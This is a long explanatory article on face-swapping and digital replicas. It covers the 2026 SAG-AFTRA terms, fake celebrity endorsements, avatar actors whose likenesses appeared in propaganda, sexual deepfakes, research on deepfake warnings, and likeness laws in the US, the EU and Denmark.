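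If a producer breaks the rules, the performer or the union can take the case to arbitration, but the arbitrator can award only money and cannot order the producer to cut the shot or delay the release. The terms set no formula for damages. If an arbitrator awarded only the missing pay, one day of unauthorised use would cost the producer $1,283 for an actor on the minimum rate. The alternative might have been another day of filming, which on *Cliff Booth* could have cost several hundred thousand dollars. The missing pay alone is therefore not much of a deterrent, though an arbitrator could award more and studios also want to stay on good terms with the union.

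### What changed in July 2026

The new agreement runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Of the members who voted, 91 per cent approved it, on a turnout of 19.25 per cent, according to FeedBagel's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify 2026 TV/Theatrical Agreement with 91.42% Approval*, which cites Deadline. About 18 per cent of eligible members therefore voted yes, and fewer than 2 per cent voted no. The low turnout may mean that members were content, or that they thought the result was certain.

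For face swapping, the most important change concerns replicas made without a scan. Under the 2023 wording, a replica made by training a network only on footage already shot for the film was arguably not employment-based, because the performer had not physically taken part in making it. It was not independently created either, because the film employed the performer. The Association of Talent Agents reports that such a replica now counts as employment-based, with all the same protections. The exceptions for stunts and doubles still apply.

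The new agreement also narrows the meaning of "scripted". A producer can now rely only on a script that the performer received by the last day they performed the scene. Suppose an actor films an argument, and the producer later rewrites the scene so that the character confesses to a murder. Under the old wording, the producer could have altered the actor's mouth movements and claimed that the result matched the script. Now the producer needs consent. The change may help stunt performers, who may work from a coordinator's instructions and never see a script. If the producer gave them no script, the producer has to show that the altered footage matches what they performed, or rely on the exception for doubles.

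Producers must now pay at least the day rate of $1,283 for an independently created replica, plus residuals where a human performer would have earned them. Under the 2023 terms, they could pay any sum the performer accepted. The minimum makes little difference to a star, but it protects an unknown actor who gets an offer like Dai Zongqi's 500 yuan, if the producer works under the American contract.

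Producers could previously use a replica to dub a performance into another language without consent, but they will need it for productions that start filming on or after 1 July 2027. This removes part of the old exception for dubbing. The agents' summary lists no similar change to the exception for doubles, and no change to a clause that lets producers alter pictures or dialogue without consent when this is necessary to sell a film in a particular market. The clause was probably written for small edits, but a producer could cite it for a change as large as the one to the Chinese release of *Together*, in which a face swap turned a gay man into a woman.

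Producers must now limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need, and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent copying. The 2023 agreement had no rules on storage. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same obligations in writing. The union has 21 days to respond. A rule like this would have settled some of the questions about the network trained on Bruce Willis's face, which stayed with the company that made it.

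The strike rules changed too. In *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), SAG-AFTRA accepted that a producer could keep using a replica during a strike if the performer had consented beforehand. A producer can no longer do so if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. A scripted stunt probably requires no consent, so visual effects artists could still put a striking actor's face on a double whom the crew had already filmed.

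The union won less on training AI systems. A producer that licenses performances to an outside company to train a public, commercial AI system must notify the union and, if asked, discuss payment. This rule does not cover a studio that trains its own private tools. It apparently would not require Netflix to notify the union before using its own productions to improve software made by InterPositive, which Netflix bought.

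### When a producer says a stunt is too dangerous

The studios rejected the "Tilly tax", a proposed fee for using a synthetic performer in a film or series. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the fee was a nonstarter because such performers were still hypothetical for the studios. Instead, the studios accepted the test of "significant additional value" for any synthetic performer in a human role. A producer that wants to use one must notify the union and bargain. If the two sides cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human performer would have earned.

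When a producer calls a fall too dangerous, the union plans to ask for a member's digital replica instead of a synthetic performer. The wording of the test supports this plan, because a synthetic performer must offer significant additional value over a replica as well as over a human on set. A replica cannot be hurt either, so safety is no reason to prefer the synthetic performer. Crabtree-Ireland says there is "very little distinction" between what the two can do, and that the main difference is that a replica copies the voice and likeness of a performer who has rights to consent and pay. The producer would need another reason, for example that the character is artificial.

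This argument has a weakness, because the footnote that exempts unrecognisable performers also exempts the customary use of digital technology to show things that nobody could do "without serious risk to life or health". If the fall is that dangerous, the producer can use the performer's replica without consent or payment for that use, though the performer would still have to agree to any scan. So the test may stop the producer from inventing a person for the fall, but the performer whose replica is used instead may earn nothing from it. The agents' summary mentions no change to the footnote. The union would do better to argue that a trained stunt performer could do the fall safely, because then the exemption would not apply.

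A fixed fee and an undefined test discourage producers in different ways. A stunt performer on the weekly minimum earns $28,710 in six weeks, and a tax of that size would hardly affect the budget of a large film. Arbitration could cost more, but nobody knows how much. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that bargaining and possibly arbitration would take about a month. That delay would hinder a late change but matter little to a producer who plans a year ahead. The tax would have applied automatically, whereas the union must now fight each case.

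### When refusing costs the job

SAG-AFTRA says in its FAQs that a producer can refuse to hire someone who will not consent to a replica. The union adds that producers could always do this, but performers now find out about the replica in advance and can decide whether they still want the job.

Knowing in advance is a real improvement on what happened to John Piccarreto, who had to choose on set between a scan and leaving. It does not make the choice free. Suppose a job pays W, and a performer thinks there is a probability p that refusing the scan will cost them the job. If they expect the scan to cost them H in future work, it makes financial sense to sign whenever

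p × W > H

Piccarreto's 26 days at $187 a day came to $4,862. If he had thought that refusing the scan carried an even chance of losing the job, refusing would have cost him $2,431 on average. He would then have been better off signing even if he expected the scan to cost him $2,000 in later work, so his signature would have shown that he needed the job, not that the scan was harmless. A star whom the production cannot replace has almost no chance of losing the job by refusing, and so can refuse or ask for more money.

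The rules are less clear when a performer already has the job before the producer asks for a scan. Under the 2014 agreement, a producer who hires an actor by the day and then doesn't use them owes a day's pay or the guaranteed amount, whichever is greater, unless the actor is at fault. The producer might argue that refusing a scan puts the actor at fault. The contract for adverts explicitly requires that a performer who refuses in good faith on the day still be paid for that day. Since July 2026, film and television producers have also needed a business reason for requesting a scan, but they don't have to give it unless someone asks.

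Actors often accept conditions they dislike to get a part, such as a haircut or a nude scene, as defenders of the system can fairly point out, but a studio can keep a scan after the job ends. The most valuable protection in the agreement is therefore the rule that a producer cannot make consent for an unrelated film a condition of the first job. If the producer asks later, a performer who refuses loses only the fee for that use, so she has a fairly free choice even if she may have had little choice about being scanned.

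A union can also make refusal safer by organising it, because a producer cannot replace a performer who refuses if all the others refuse too. In December 2025 the British performers' union Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to be scanned on set. About 99 per cent of those who voted said yes, on a turnout of roughly three-quarters. The ballot was indicative, held to put pressure on producers during negotiations, and Equity would have needed a formal one before members could refuse together with legal protection.

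Studios also set their own rules. In 2025 guidance, Netflix told the companies that make its programmes not to use generative AI to replace performances or union-covered work without consent, and to consult Netflix about sensitive uses. The guidance can cover productions in countries where SAG-AFTRA's contract does not apply. But Netflix can change it, and it gives performers no right to arbitration if a producer ignores it.

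## How are people harmed when their face is used without consent or beyond it?

Most people whose faces appear in scam adverts or fake sexual videos never had a contract with the makers, so the union's rules on replicas do little to protect them. Others signed an agreement and found out later how much it allowed.

The harm takes four main forms. Someone may use a person's face with no consent at all, as in a fake celebrity endorsement. A person may sign a licence that permits much more than they understood. A licensee may use a person's face to deliver a message that damages that person, such as propaganda for a military ruler. Or someone may put a person's face into sexual material.

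Professional productions cause some of this harm, for example by using Dilraba Dilmurat's face without permission and scanning extras without explanation. Scam adverts, propaganda and sexual deepfakes mostly come from people outside the film industry who use the same kind of software.

### Fake endorsements

In October 2023 Tom Hanks warned his Instagram followers about a dental plan advert that used an AI version of him without his involvement. CyberGuy's *How Tom Hanks’ fake AI dental plan video is just the beginning* predicted more fakes like it, and Hanks was soon a target again. According to Fortune (2025), he has also warned about adverts that used his name and voice to promote "miracle cures and wonder drugs".

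One of these adverts, for a diabetes treatment, was on YouTube six months after Hanks first reported it, according to MediaPost's *Deepfake Tom Hanks Diabetes Ad Still Running On YouTube*. A Google spokesperson said someone had added it only a few days earlier. Google then suspended the account, removed its other adverts and closed two YouTube channels. MediaPost and Google could both be right if scammers keep uploading the same video from new accounts, in which case they lose very little with each removal.

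In May 2025 Jamie Lee Curtis publicly asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to remove a fake advert. Its makers had taken an interview she gave to the news channel MSNBC during the Los Angeles fires and changed her words. The advert came down after her appeal. Curtis said that she was known for telling the truth, and that the fake "diminishes my opportunities to actually speak my truth". The makers probably needed no double, because the footage already showed her face and body. They altered her speech much as a film producer does when dubbing an actor into another language, but they did not have her consent.

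Scammers also fake people who are much less famous. Full Fact's *Revealed* found deepfakes of academics and doctors promoting supplements on TikTok and Instagram. Doctors who have appeared on health podcasts are easy to fake because there is plenty of footage of them talking. A fake of the British television doctor Hilary Jones was still on Facebook, though with a label saying fact-checkers had examined it. These fakes could harm viewers more than a fake Hanks, since people have better reasons to take medical advice from a doctor.

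Nobody seems to have a reliable count of AI-generated scam endorsements. Luke Arrigoni, who runs Loti, a company that searches the internet for unauthorised images of its clients, told The Ankler that there were thousands "every day, with every client". Loti makes its money from this problem, so his figure suggests only that the adverts are common.

At the Venice Film Festival in September 2026, George Clooney complained about AI videos he had seen of himself sitting with Obama and talking about "insane things", according to TechRadar's *I’ve seen AIs of me sitting with Obama talking about insane things*. ThePrint's *Why George Clooney doesn’t want to be in a tampon ad* (2026) reported that he also mentioned a tampon commercial, as a joke about what AI could make him do after his death.

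### Actors who sold their likeness

Avatar companies film an actor and use the footage to make a digital presenter. A customer picks the presenter, types a script and gets a video of that actor delivering it. The software generates the whole performance, so no double is involved. Filming typically takes half a day with a green screen and a teleprompter, according to AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms -- and regretted it* (2025).

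*He sold his likeness. Now his avatar is shilling supplements on TikTok* (AFP and The New York Times, 2025) covers several actors who sold their likenesses.

| Actor | Payment | What the avatar appeared in |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Jacqmein, Dallas | $750 and a trip to the Bay Area | Adverts for insurance quotes, horoscopes, a puzzle app and a "male performance" supplement |
| Tracy Fetter, Bay Area | Less than $1,000 | Adverts including one for a tree-cutting service |
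| Unnamed performer | $500 | A fibre supplement advert aimed at gay men, in which the avatar described sexual preferences |
| Adam Coy, New York | $1,000 for one year | Videos of a man from the future announcing disasters |
| Simon Lee, South Korea | Not reported | Adverts in which a "surgeon" or "gynaecologist" recommended dubious health cures |
| Connor Yeates, Britain | €4,600 for three years | Videos promoting Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a coup |

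Jacqmein's case shows how broadly consent can be applied. An outside agency told him it was gathering footage for adverts on TikTok over one year. He and another actor said the agency had not mentioned other products belonging to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. But the contract allowed use by "third parties", which apparently covered ByteDance's video-editing app CapCut. TikTok said the terms of the contracts were clear. It also said that it ends partnerships with agencies that do not meet its standards, and that it had not worked directly with the company that did the filming.

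The contract only partly explains what happened, because advertisers also broke TikTok's terms by downloading videos from its tools and running them elsewhere without the AI label. Jacqmein saw himself on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. YouTube removed the supplement advert after he found it and complained.

The pay looks very low next to union rates. At the American union minimum of $10,427.60 for a replica advert that streams for a year, Jacqmein's adverts for insurance, horoscopes and puzzles would have earned him $31,282.80, about 42 times the $750 he got. This comparison is generous to him, because many small advertisers would never hire a union actor. Tarzo, an Israeli advertising company that has used TikTok's avatars, sometimes paid people $20 to $50 to record a video. At those rates, $750 would buy 15 to 37 videos, whereas advertisers can make any number with an avatar. Performers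 get no royalties, though several said the agency had led them to expect some.

Fetter is content with the deal. She assumed someone would eventually animate pictures of her anyway and thought she might as well be paid. She finds the tree-cutting advert "kind of creepy" but will probably renew the deal.

Lee and Coy had almost no way to undo what they had signed. Lee's contract prevented him from getting the videos removed. Coy's contract banned only pornography and association with alcohol or tobacco, so the disaster videos were allowed. Jeanne Fromer, a law professor at New York University, told The New York Times that performers unhappy with how they appear probably have little legal recourse. Stars usually have more control, as José Mourinho had over his scripts and Bruce Willis apparently had over the number of campaigns. The avatar actors licensed their faces before the scripts were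 written, for use by customers they would never meet.

### Avatars in propaganda

Yeates was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he signed with Synthesia, a London company. Another British actor, Dan Dewhirst, signed with Synthesia in 2021 and later found his likeness in pro-government Venezuelan videos, according to the Wikipedia article *Synthesia (company)*. Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) reported that Venezuelan state television had shown such videos as if they came from an American news channel. Synthesia's AI presenters also appeared on a fictitious pro-China channel called Wolf News.

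Synthesia said the makers of the Burkina Faso videos had broken its terms and that it had banned the user. According to a VICE report in the AI Incident Database, one of the same avatars had appeared in Synthesia's own promotional video, with a script promising that the company's moderators made it "impossible to spread misinformation". Alexandru Voica, the company's head of corporate affairs, later told AFP that the videos got through partly because of a gap in enforcement for content that was accurate but polarising.

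That explanation leaves out part of the actors' problem. A moderator looking for false statements would approve a video that praises a military ruler without factual errors. The actor is still harmed, because people who recognise the face may think the actor supports the regime.

Synthesia has since changed its terms. *Synthesia launches talent experience program* (Voica, 2025) says that actors can opt out at any time and that the company then deletes their avatars. Customers may not use the stock avatars in paid social media adverts. Opting out prevents new videos but does not remove those that customers have already downloaded.

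The company also set aside $1 million in shares for options, which go to actors whose avatars are popular or appear in its marketing. An actor whose face a propagandist used once might therefore get nothing. If the company divided the shares equally among its roughly 230 avatars, each actor would get about $4,350, close to what Yeates earned for three years. Other companies are less strict, and an AFP journalist got an avatar on a rival platform to make outrageous statements.

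### Casting calls that collect faces

The actors in the table at least knew they were selling their likeness. Turitz (2026) warns in *AI and Acting*, a guide from the casting site Casting Networks, that some fake casting calls and talent agencies now hide the sale in the paperwork. He tells actors to look out for phrases such as "digital simulation" and "technology now known or hereafter devised", and for requests to scan them.

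Turitz names no victim, so it is unclear how common the scam is. Casting Networks also benefits from the guide's advice to stick to legitimate sites such as its own. The phrase "now known or hereafter devised" is common in ordinary entertainment contracts, where it lets a studio release a film in a format that doesn't exist yet. It is a reason to ask what the contract covers, but it does not prove fraud.

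The scam is plausible because an audition tape resembles the footage an avatar needs. Craig Brommers, the marketing chief of American Eagle, told The New York Times that he made a TikTok avatar of himself by talking to a camera for five to seven minutes about anything. An actor who sends a fake agency a tape of that length may already have given it enough material to make an avatar, whatever the contract allows.

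Turitz advises actors to refuse every offer to buy their digital likeness, whatever the purpose. That is safe advice, but it rules out limited licences like Joey Wang's. A narrower rule, which Turitz also recommends, is to refuse any deal that does not name the project, the platforms and the end date.

### Sexual deepfakes

Most deepfake videos in published counts have been pornographic. In 2019 the detection company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96 per cent as non-consensual pornography. In 2023 the company Security Hero counted 95,820 videos, of which 98 per cent were pornographic. On these figures, the number of sexual deepfakes rose from about 14,100 to about 93,900 in four years. Security Hero found that 99 per cent of the people targeted were women and 94 per cent worked in entertainment.

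Both counts are old, and both probably miss most videos shared in private messages. They may also overstate the share of victims who are famous, because fakes of famous people are more likely to appear on public websites.

Cara Hunter was campaigning for a seat in Northern Ireland's Assembly in 2022 when a fake sexual video of her spread among voters. Nobody can tell how many votes she lost because of it, but she won by only 14, so it could easily have changed the result. Hunter later welcomed Synthesia's programme for actors, and Voica quotes her support for its rules against misuse.

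A sexual deepfake can hurt someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. The victim has still lost control over who sees her presented this way, and colleagues or strangers may have watched it. A correction therefore helps less than it does with a fake advert, which does harm mainly because people believe it.

*Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, a research review, suggests that media coverage may have made these videos seem less important than political disinformation. It also describes a survey in which people held platforms less responsible for regulating deepfakes when the content was funny.

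In November 2026 about 5,000 members of the union Equity, including Ian McKellen and Olivia Colman, signed a letter pressing the British government to act, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses*. The letter cited "abusive sexualized videos of women". The performers want people to have a legal right over their own likeness, voice and mannerisms.

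The American union contract limits this kind of harm in professional productions, but if an actress agrees to a nude scene and then changes her mind, the production could still put her face on a double without breaking the contract. To her, this could feel much like having no say.

### The person whose body it is

Face-swapped pornography harms the performer whose body is shown as well as the person whose face is added. The performer agreed to a particular scene, usually for pay and under a chosen name. The makers of the deepfake present the performer's body as someone else's, without payment or credit, and involve the performer in an attack on a stranger. The counts above do not include these performers.

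Doubles on film sets face a milder version of the same risk. A dancer might agree to double for an actress in a party scene, and the producer might later recut the footage so that the character seems to be undressing for a lover. Most viewers will blame or admire the actress, because her face is on screen, but the dancer's friends may still recognise a tattoo or a way of moving. To object in public, the dancer would have to reveal that she was the double, which her contract may forbid. Sarah Lane said she came under pressure to keep quiet merely about who had done the dancing in *Black Swan*.

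There seems to be no documented case of a professional production doing this to a double. Doing so would probably breach the American contract if the new scene counted as a sex scene. If the scene were only embarrassing, the contract's exceptions might protect the producer, so the dancer would be safer if her own contract set the scene's limits.

### What viewers believe afterwards

A fake can damage a person's reputation if viewers believe it, if they think worse of the person despite knowing it is fake, or if it makes them so suspicious that they doubt genuine footage.

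In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested all three with a face swap. They filmed an actor as John Carter, an invented local official who admits in a bar to taking a bribe. They used the program DeepFaceLab to replace the actor's face with another actor's. In the main version of the experiment, 275 Americans each watched the real video, the swapped one or a control video in which a slot machine drowned out the confession. Some saw a warning first, and everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

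| Warning before the video | Face-swapped video | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 | 1.29 |

People who watched the control video gave an average rating of −0.29. The swapped confession therefore raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with the specific warning, so more than a third of the effect remained. Without a warning, the face swap was about as convincing as the real film.

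Some people kept blaming Carter even though they accepted that the video was fake. In an earlier test with 175 people, 52 of those who saw the warning and the swapped video agreed that it was a deepfake. Of these, 28 (54 per cent) still judged him guilty because of what he said in it, compared with 12 per cent of people who saw the control. A third test, with 223 people in Britain, had similar results with a fully generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, made from a single three-minute recording of the actress.

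A good objection to these findings is that Carter does not exist, so the viewers were judging a character in a story, and the confession was nearly all they knew about him. They might reasonably have decided that he was guilty in the story while knowing that the film was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect. People who know Tom Hanks from decades of films have much more to weigh against a fake, so a warning might work better for him than for an unknown actor.

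*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found much the same pattern in two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, then watched a fake witness, made with Synthesia's software, name a politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and probably false reduced belief in the politician's guilt but did not remove it. When the researchers also introduced the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions, the warning and introduction together cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with an unwarned video of a witness introduced as a respected doctor.

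Spearing and colleagues point out that discrediting the witness would also be a bad remedy in real life. The woman on screen never made the accusation, so attacking her character would harm someone whose face had already been misused. The warning in their study filled the screen for at least five seconds. Labels on social media are often a few small words, so they may work less well.

Other research suggests that a lie may be little more convincing as a video than in other formats. In 2020 researchers showed 5,724 Americans an invented scandal about the politician Elizabeth Warren as a deepfake video, audio, text or a skit. The deepfake deceived people no more than the other versions did, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. But the review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* reports two experiments in which people found misinformation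 more vivid and credible as a deepfake than as text. It also describes a study in which a deepfake lowered people's opinion of a politician even though they did not find it credible.

These results may not apply to fake endorsements. A rumour about Warren works as text because its effect comes from the claim, but an advert for a dental plan uses Hanks's face because people like and trust him. None of these experiments measured whether a fake endorsement makes people think less of the actor, so how much such adverts harm performers like Hanks and Curtis remains a matter of judgement.

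### Doubting real footage

Warnings can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In the John Carter experiment, telling viewers that the real confession was a deepfake reduced the confession's effect by about 36 per cent. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people watched five videos, one of them fake, after a warning that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6 per cent picked out just the fake, about the same as if each had chosen one video at random. Nearly half labelled more than one video as fake.

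This doubt harms performers who make a living from endorsements. Suppose an actor makes one genuine advert and scammers make three fakes that each reach as many people. Any one of these adverts that a viewer sees has only a one-in-four chance of being genuine. Viewers who cannot tell them apart therefore have less reason to trust the genuine advert, which makes it worth less to the brand that paid for it.

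The same doubt can protect people who deserve criticism. Someone who dismisses real evidence as fake can gain what researchers call the "liar's dividend". Clooney said in Venice that AI "makes you question things that really do exist", according to The A.V. Club's *George Clooney doesn't trust the government to regulate AI*. Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* summarises research in which politicians who falsely called a scandal fake news kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent.

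Falsely claiming that evidence was fake worked less well when there was video of the wrongdoing, but a newer experiment in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that politicians may succeed in discrediting genuine recordings too. An actor filmed abusing a crew member could try the same defence, and the crew member would then have to prove that the footage was real.

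## Which laws protect a face, and should the software itself be restricted?

Most laws that protect a person's face restrict how people use copies of it, not the software that makes them. That is probably the right approach for the tools used in film and advertising. Its weakness is enforcement, because someone whose face is used without permission usually has to find the person responsible.

### The right of publicity and films

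In the United States, the oldest protection is the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, face or voice. It exists only in state law, so its strength varies by state. California's statute covers anyone who knowingly uses a person's likeness on products or in advertising without consent. The person can claim their losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus the profits from that use. The fake dental advert with Tom Hanks is a clear breach, but Hanks would need to identify the advertiser to make a claim.

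Films have much more freedom, because the US Constitution protects them as speech. In 2017 the actress Olivia de Havilland sued the network FX over *Feud*, a drama series in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. A California appeal court ruled for FX in 2018. If the law required permission, famous people could block films about their lives.

But Zeta-Jones used her own face. Courts in California ask whether a work transforms a person's likeness into something new or mostly reproduces it. In 2013 a federal appeals court applied this test to a video game that showed the college quarterback Sam Keller playing football, and let his claim against Electronic Arts go ahead. A film that put a star's face on an unknown actor in an ordinary dramatic role would be closer to the football game than to *Feud*, because it would show the star acting, which is what made the star famous. The studio could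 reply that it had put the face into a new story. No court seems to have decided this question for a feature film.

A similar dispute arose before digital face replacement existed. Crispin Glover did not return for *Back to the Future Part II* (1989), so the filmmakers gave another actor, Jeffrey Weissman, prosthetics modelled on Glover's face and mixed in old footage of Glover. Glover sued, but the case settled and set no precedent.

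### *Young v. NeoCortext*

One notable case has tested the right of publicity against a face-swapping app. Reface, made by the company NeoCortext, lets users put their own faces on celebrities in pictures and clips. Kyland Young, a contestant on the American reality show *Big Brother*, was among those celebrities and sued NeoCortext in California in 2023. He argued that the images and clips given to free users, which were stamped with the app's name, served as adverts for the paid version.

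NeoCortext asked the court to throw the case out, arguing that copyright law overrode Young's claim and that a swapped picture was a transformed work. The judge refused in September 2023, noting that although the face had changed, Young's body still appeared in the setting that had made him known. A federal appeal court upheld the decision in December 2024. Both rulings only allowed the case to continue, and there seems to be no published judgment on whether NeoCortext broke the law.

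Young was in a double's position, since the app kept his body and covered his face. The rulings suggest that a person can keep some rights in a picture after somebody else's face goes on it. Few stunt doubles could rely on them, because viewers must be able to recognise the person, and a double has normally agreed to the work. They could help a well-known dancer or a pornographic performer whose body fans would recognise.

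### California, New York and Tennessee

Since 1 January 2025, California has not enforced a contract clause on digital replicas if three conditions are all met: the clause lets a company use a replica in place of work the performer would have done in person, the clause does not reasonably describe the intended uses, and the performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union contract that covers replicas. A vague clause can therefore still be enforced if a lawyer negotiated it. New York adopted nearly the same rule, also for new performances from 1 January 2025.

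These laws mainly help people without a union contract, but they might not have helped the actors who sold their likeness to avatar companies. A company could argue that an avatar selling horoscopes did not replace in-person work, because the advertiser would never have hired an actor.

California's law on dead performers, which took effect on the same day, applies to films directly. For 70 years after a performer's death, anyone who uses a digital replica of them in a film, series or recording needs permission from whoever holds their rights. There are exceptions for news, satire, criticism, fleeting use, and documentary or biographical portrayals of the performer as themselves. A breach costs $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater. The $10,000 minimum is less than a tenth of the average price of one replaced head in *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*, so a big studio is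 deterred instead by the risk of a larger damages claim or a public quarrel with the family.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since 1 July 2024, added voices to the state's protection of names and likenesses. It also makes a company liable for distributing a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's likeness or voice without authorisation. A face-swapping program only produces likenesses, but it works the same way with or without permission, so a court would probably have to look at how the maker promotes it and who uses it. There seems to be no reported ruling on this.

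### Federal law in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, websites that mainly carry users' posts have had to give victims a way to request removal, and to take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. The Act does not cover fake adverts or propaganda. It probably also gives little protection to the performer whose body appears in a face-swapped video, because the criminal offence excludes what a person voluntarily exposed in a commercial setting.

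The union contract may allow a film producer to put an actress's face on a nude double after she has withdrawn from the scene, but the Act has no exception for doubles. If she could show that she had not consented to the image and that its release harmed her, the producer might face something much more serious than arbitration.

The proposed NO FAKES Act would go further by creating a federal right over a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms supported it. But Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. If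 the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would let a living person license their replica but not sell the right to it. A licence would last at most ten years, and would need a signature and a "reasonably specific description" of the uses. Khaby Lame's $975 million deal, which included the right to build an AI copy of him, would have to fit within those limits if the bill governed it. The limits would not apply where a union contract covers replicas, so most Hollywood face replacement would continue as before. After a licence expired, a studio could keep showing a finished film but could not use the licence to make new shots.

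The bill would impose liability for releasing an unauthorised replica to the public, not for making one. An effects company that kept a network trained on an actress's face but released nothing would not break this rule. The bill exempts news, satire, commentary, fleeting uses, and documentaries or biographical works that do not give a false impression of the person's participation. None of these covers sexually explicit material.

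The bill would ban a product only if its maker designed it primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, it has little other commercial use, or the maker promotes it for that purpose. It explicitly protects other tools, even when a customer misuses them. It would ban an app advertised as a way to undress a particular celebrity, but probably not Faceswap or DeepFaceLab.

Most of the opposition to the NO FAKES Act concerns speech and websites. Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns in committee, and Alex Padilla questioned the duties on platforms, Cogent Strategies reported. Trendacosta (2026) wrote in *Tell Congress*, for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms. A website that leaves up a replica after a valid complaint risks a lawsuit, and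 removing the replica protects it, so a cautious site will sometimes remove lawful satire. The sponsors' answer is a counter-notice procedure that lets the person who posted the material object, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office. Even with this procedure, the satire might be offline while its topic is in the news.

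The rule on repeat uploads also has a gap. Sites that mainly carry users' uploads would have to remove later copies that match the original file, but advertising networks would have to remove only the copy named in the complaint. Scam adverts like the ones using Hanks's face could therefore return more easily than an ordinary uploaded video, unless a court treated an advert on YouTube as a user upload. The bill would also override future state laws on replicas, so states could not easily close the gap.

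### Labels in Europe and a likeness right in Denmark

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. It defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered material that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional" work, the producer only has to disclose that it contains such material, in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. A line in the credits might be enough for a feature film, but an advert would probably need a more prominent notice unless it was plainly fiction.

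The rule depends more on the method than on what the audience sees. A shot could need a disclosure if a trained network put an actress's face on a stunt double, but not if artists built and animated the same head by hand, as on *Pretty Lethal*. Viewers would be equally mistaken about who did the stunt in both cases. New York's disclosure law for adverts also covers older computer graphics, but it does not cover depictions of recognisable people.

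Makers of AI tools have a separate duty to mark their software's output in a form that other software can detect. A 2026 amendment gave makers of tools already on the market until December 2026 to comply. The Act exempts much open-source software from its other rules, but not from this one. Copies of a program downloaded years ago will still produce unmarked video.

Denmark wants to give everyone a right over their likeness. Karttunen (2026), in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a research note for the European Parliament, described the plan as a novel use of copyright law to create personality rights, and noted a debate over whether new rights are needed. An early draft published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, would forbid anyone to release a realistic digital imitation of a performer's performance without the performer's consent. That would protect an actor from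 a generated copy but do less for a stunt double whose face is covered, because the performance on screen is the double's own.

The Danish law has taken longer than its supporters expected. Parties in parliament reached an agreement in 2025 and planned a vote in the 2025–26 session, but Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported the bill's introduction on 8 October 2026. The bill still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026).

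Under the 2025 agreement, people who broke the rules would face no fines or prison. The aim was to get material removed, and platforms that refused would face fines, according to the legal commentary *Denmark political parties agree to protect Danes against deepfakes*. Victims could claim compensation only under Denmark's general civil rules. This approach suits cases where nobody can find the culprit but the video is on a well-known site. It is weaker against a production company that uses a face without permission and has already earned its money by the time the film is removed.

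### Peter Cushing and the British letter

Britain has no general right of publicity, so people have tried other legal arguments, as in a dispute over *Rogue One: A Star Wars Story* (2016). Peter Cushing, who played Grand Moff Tarkin in the original *Star Wars*, died in 1994. In *Rogue One*, the actor Guy Henry played Tarkin, and ILM gave him a digital version of Cushing's face. The filmmakers had an agreement with Cushing's estate.

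Tyburn Film Productions, a British company, said it also had to agree. Cushing had promised Tyburn in 1993 that nobody would recreate him with special effects without its consent. Tyburn sued Lucasfilm and a related company for unjust enrichment, a claim that one party has unfairly gained at another's expense. Lower courts let the claim go ahead, but the Court of Appeal ended it in December 2025, ruling that the studio had not gained at Tyburn's expense in the sense the law requires.

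The dispute was about Cushing's promise to Tyburn, and the court did not decide whether a studio needs permission to recreate a dead actor. Laws like California's require permission, which makes it more important to know who holds the right. The NO FAKES Act would settle some of these disputes by limiting licences that people grant while alive to ten years. Under such a rule, Cushing's promise would probably have expired in 2003.

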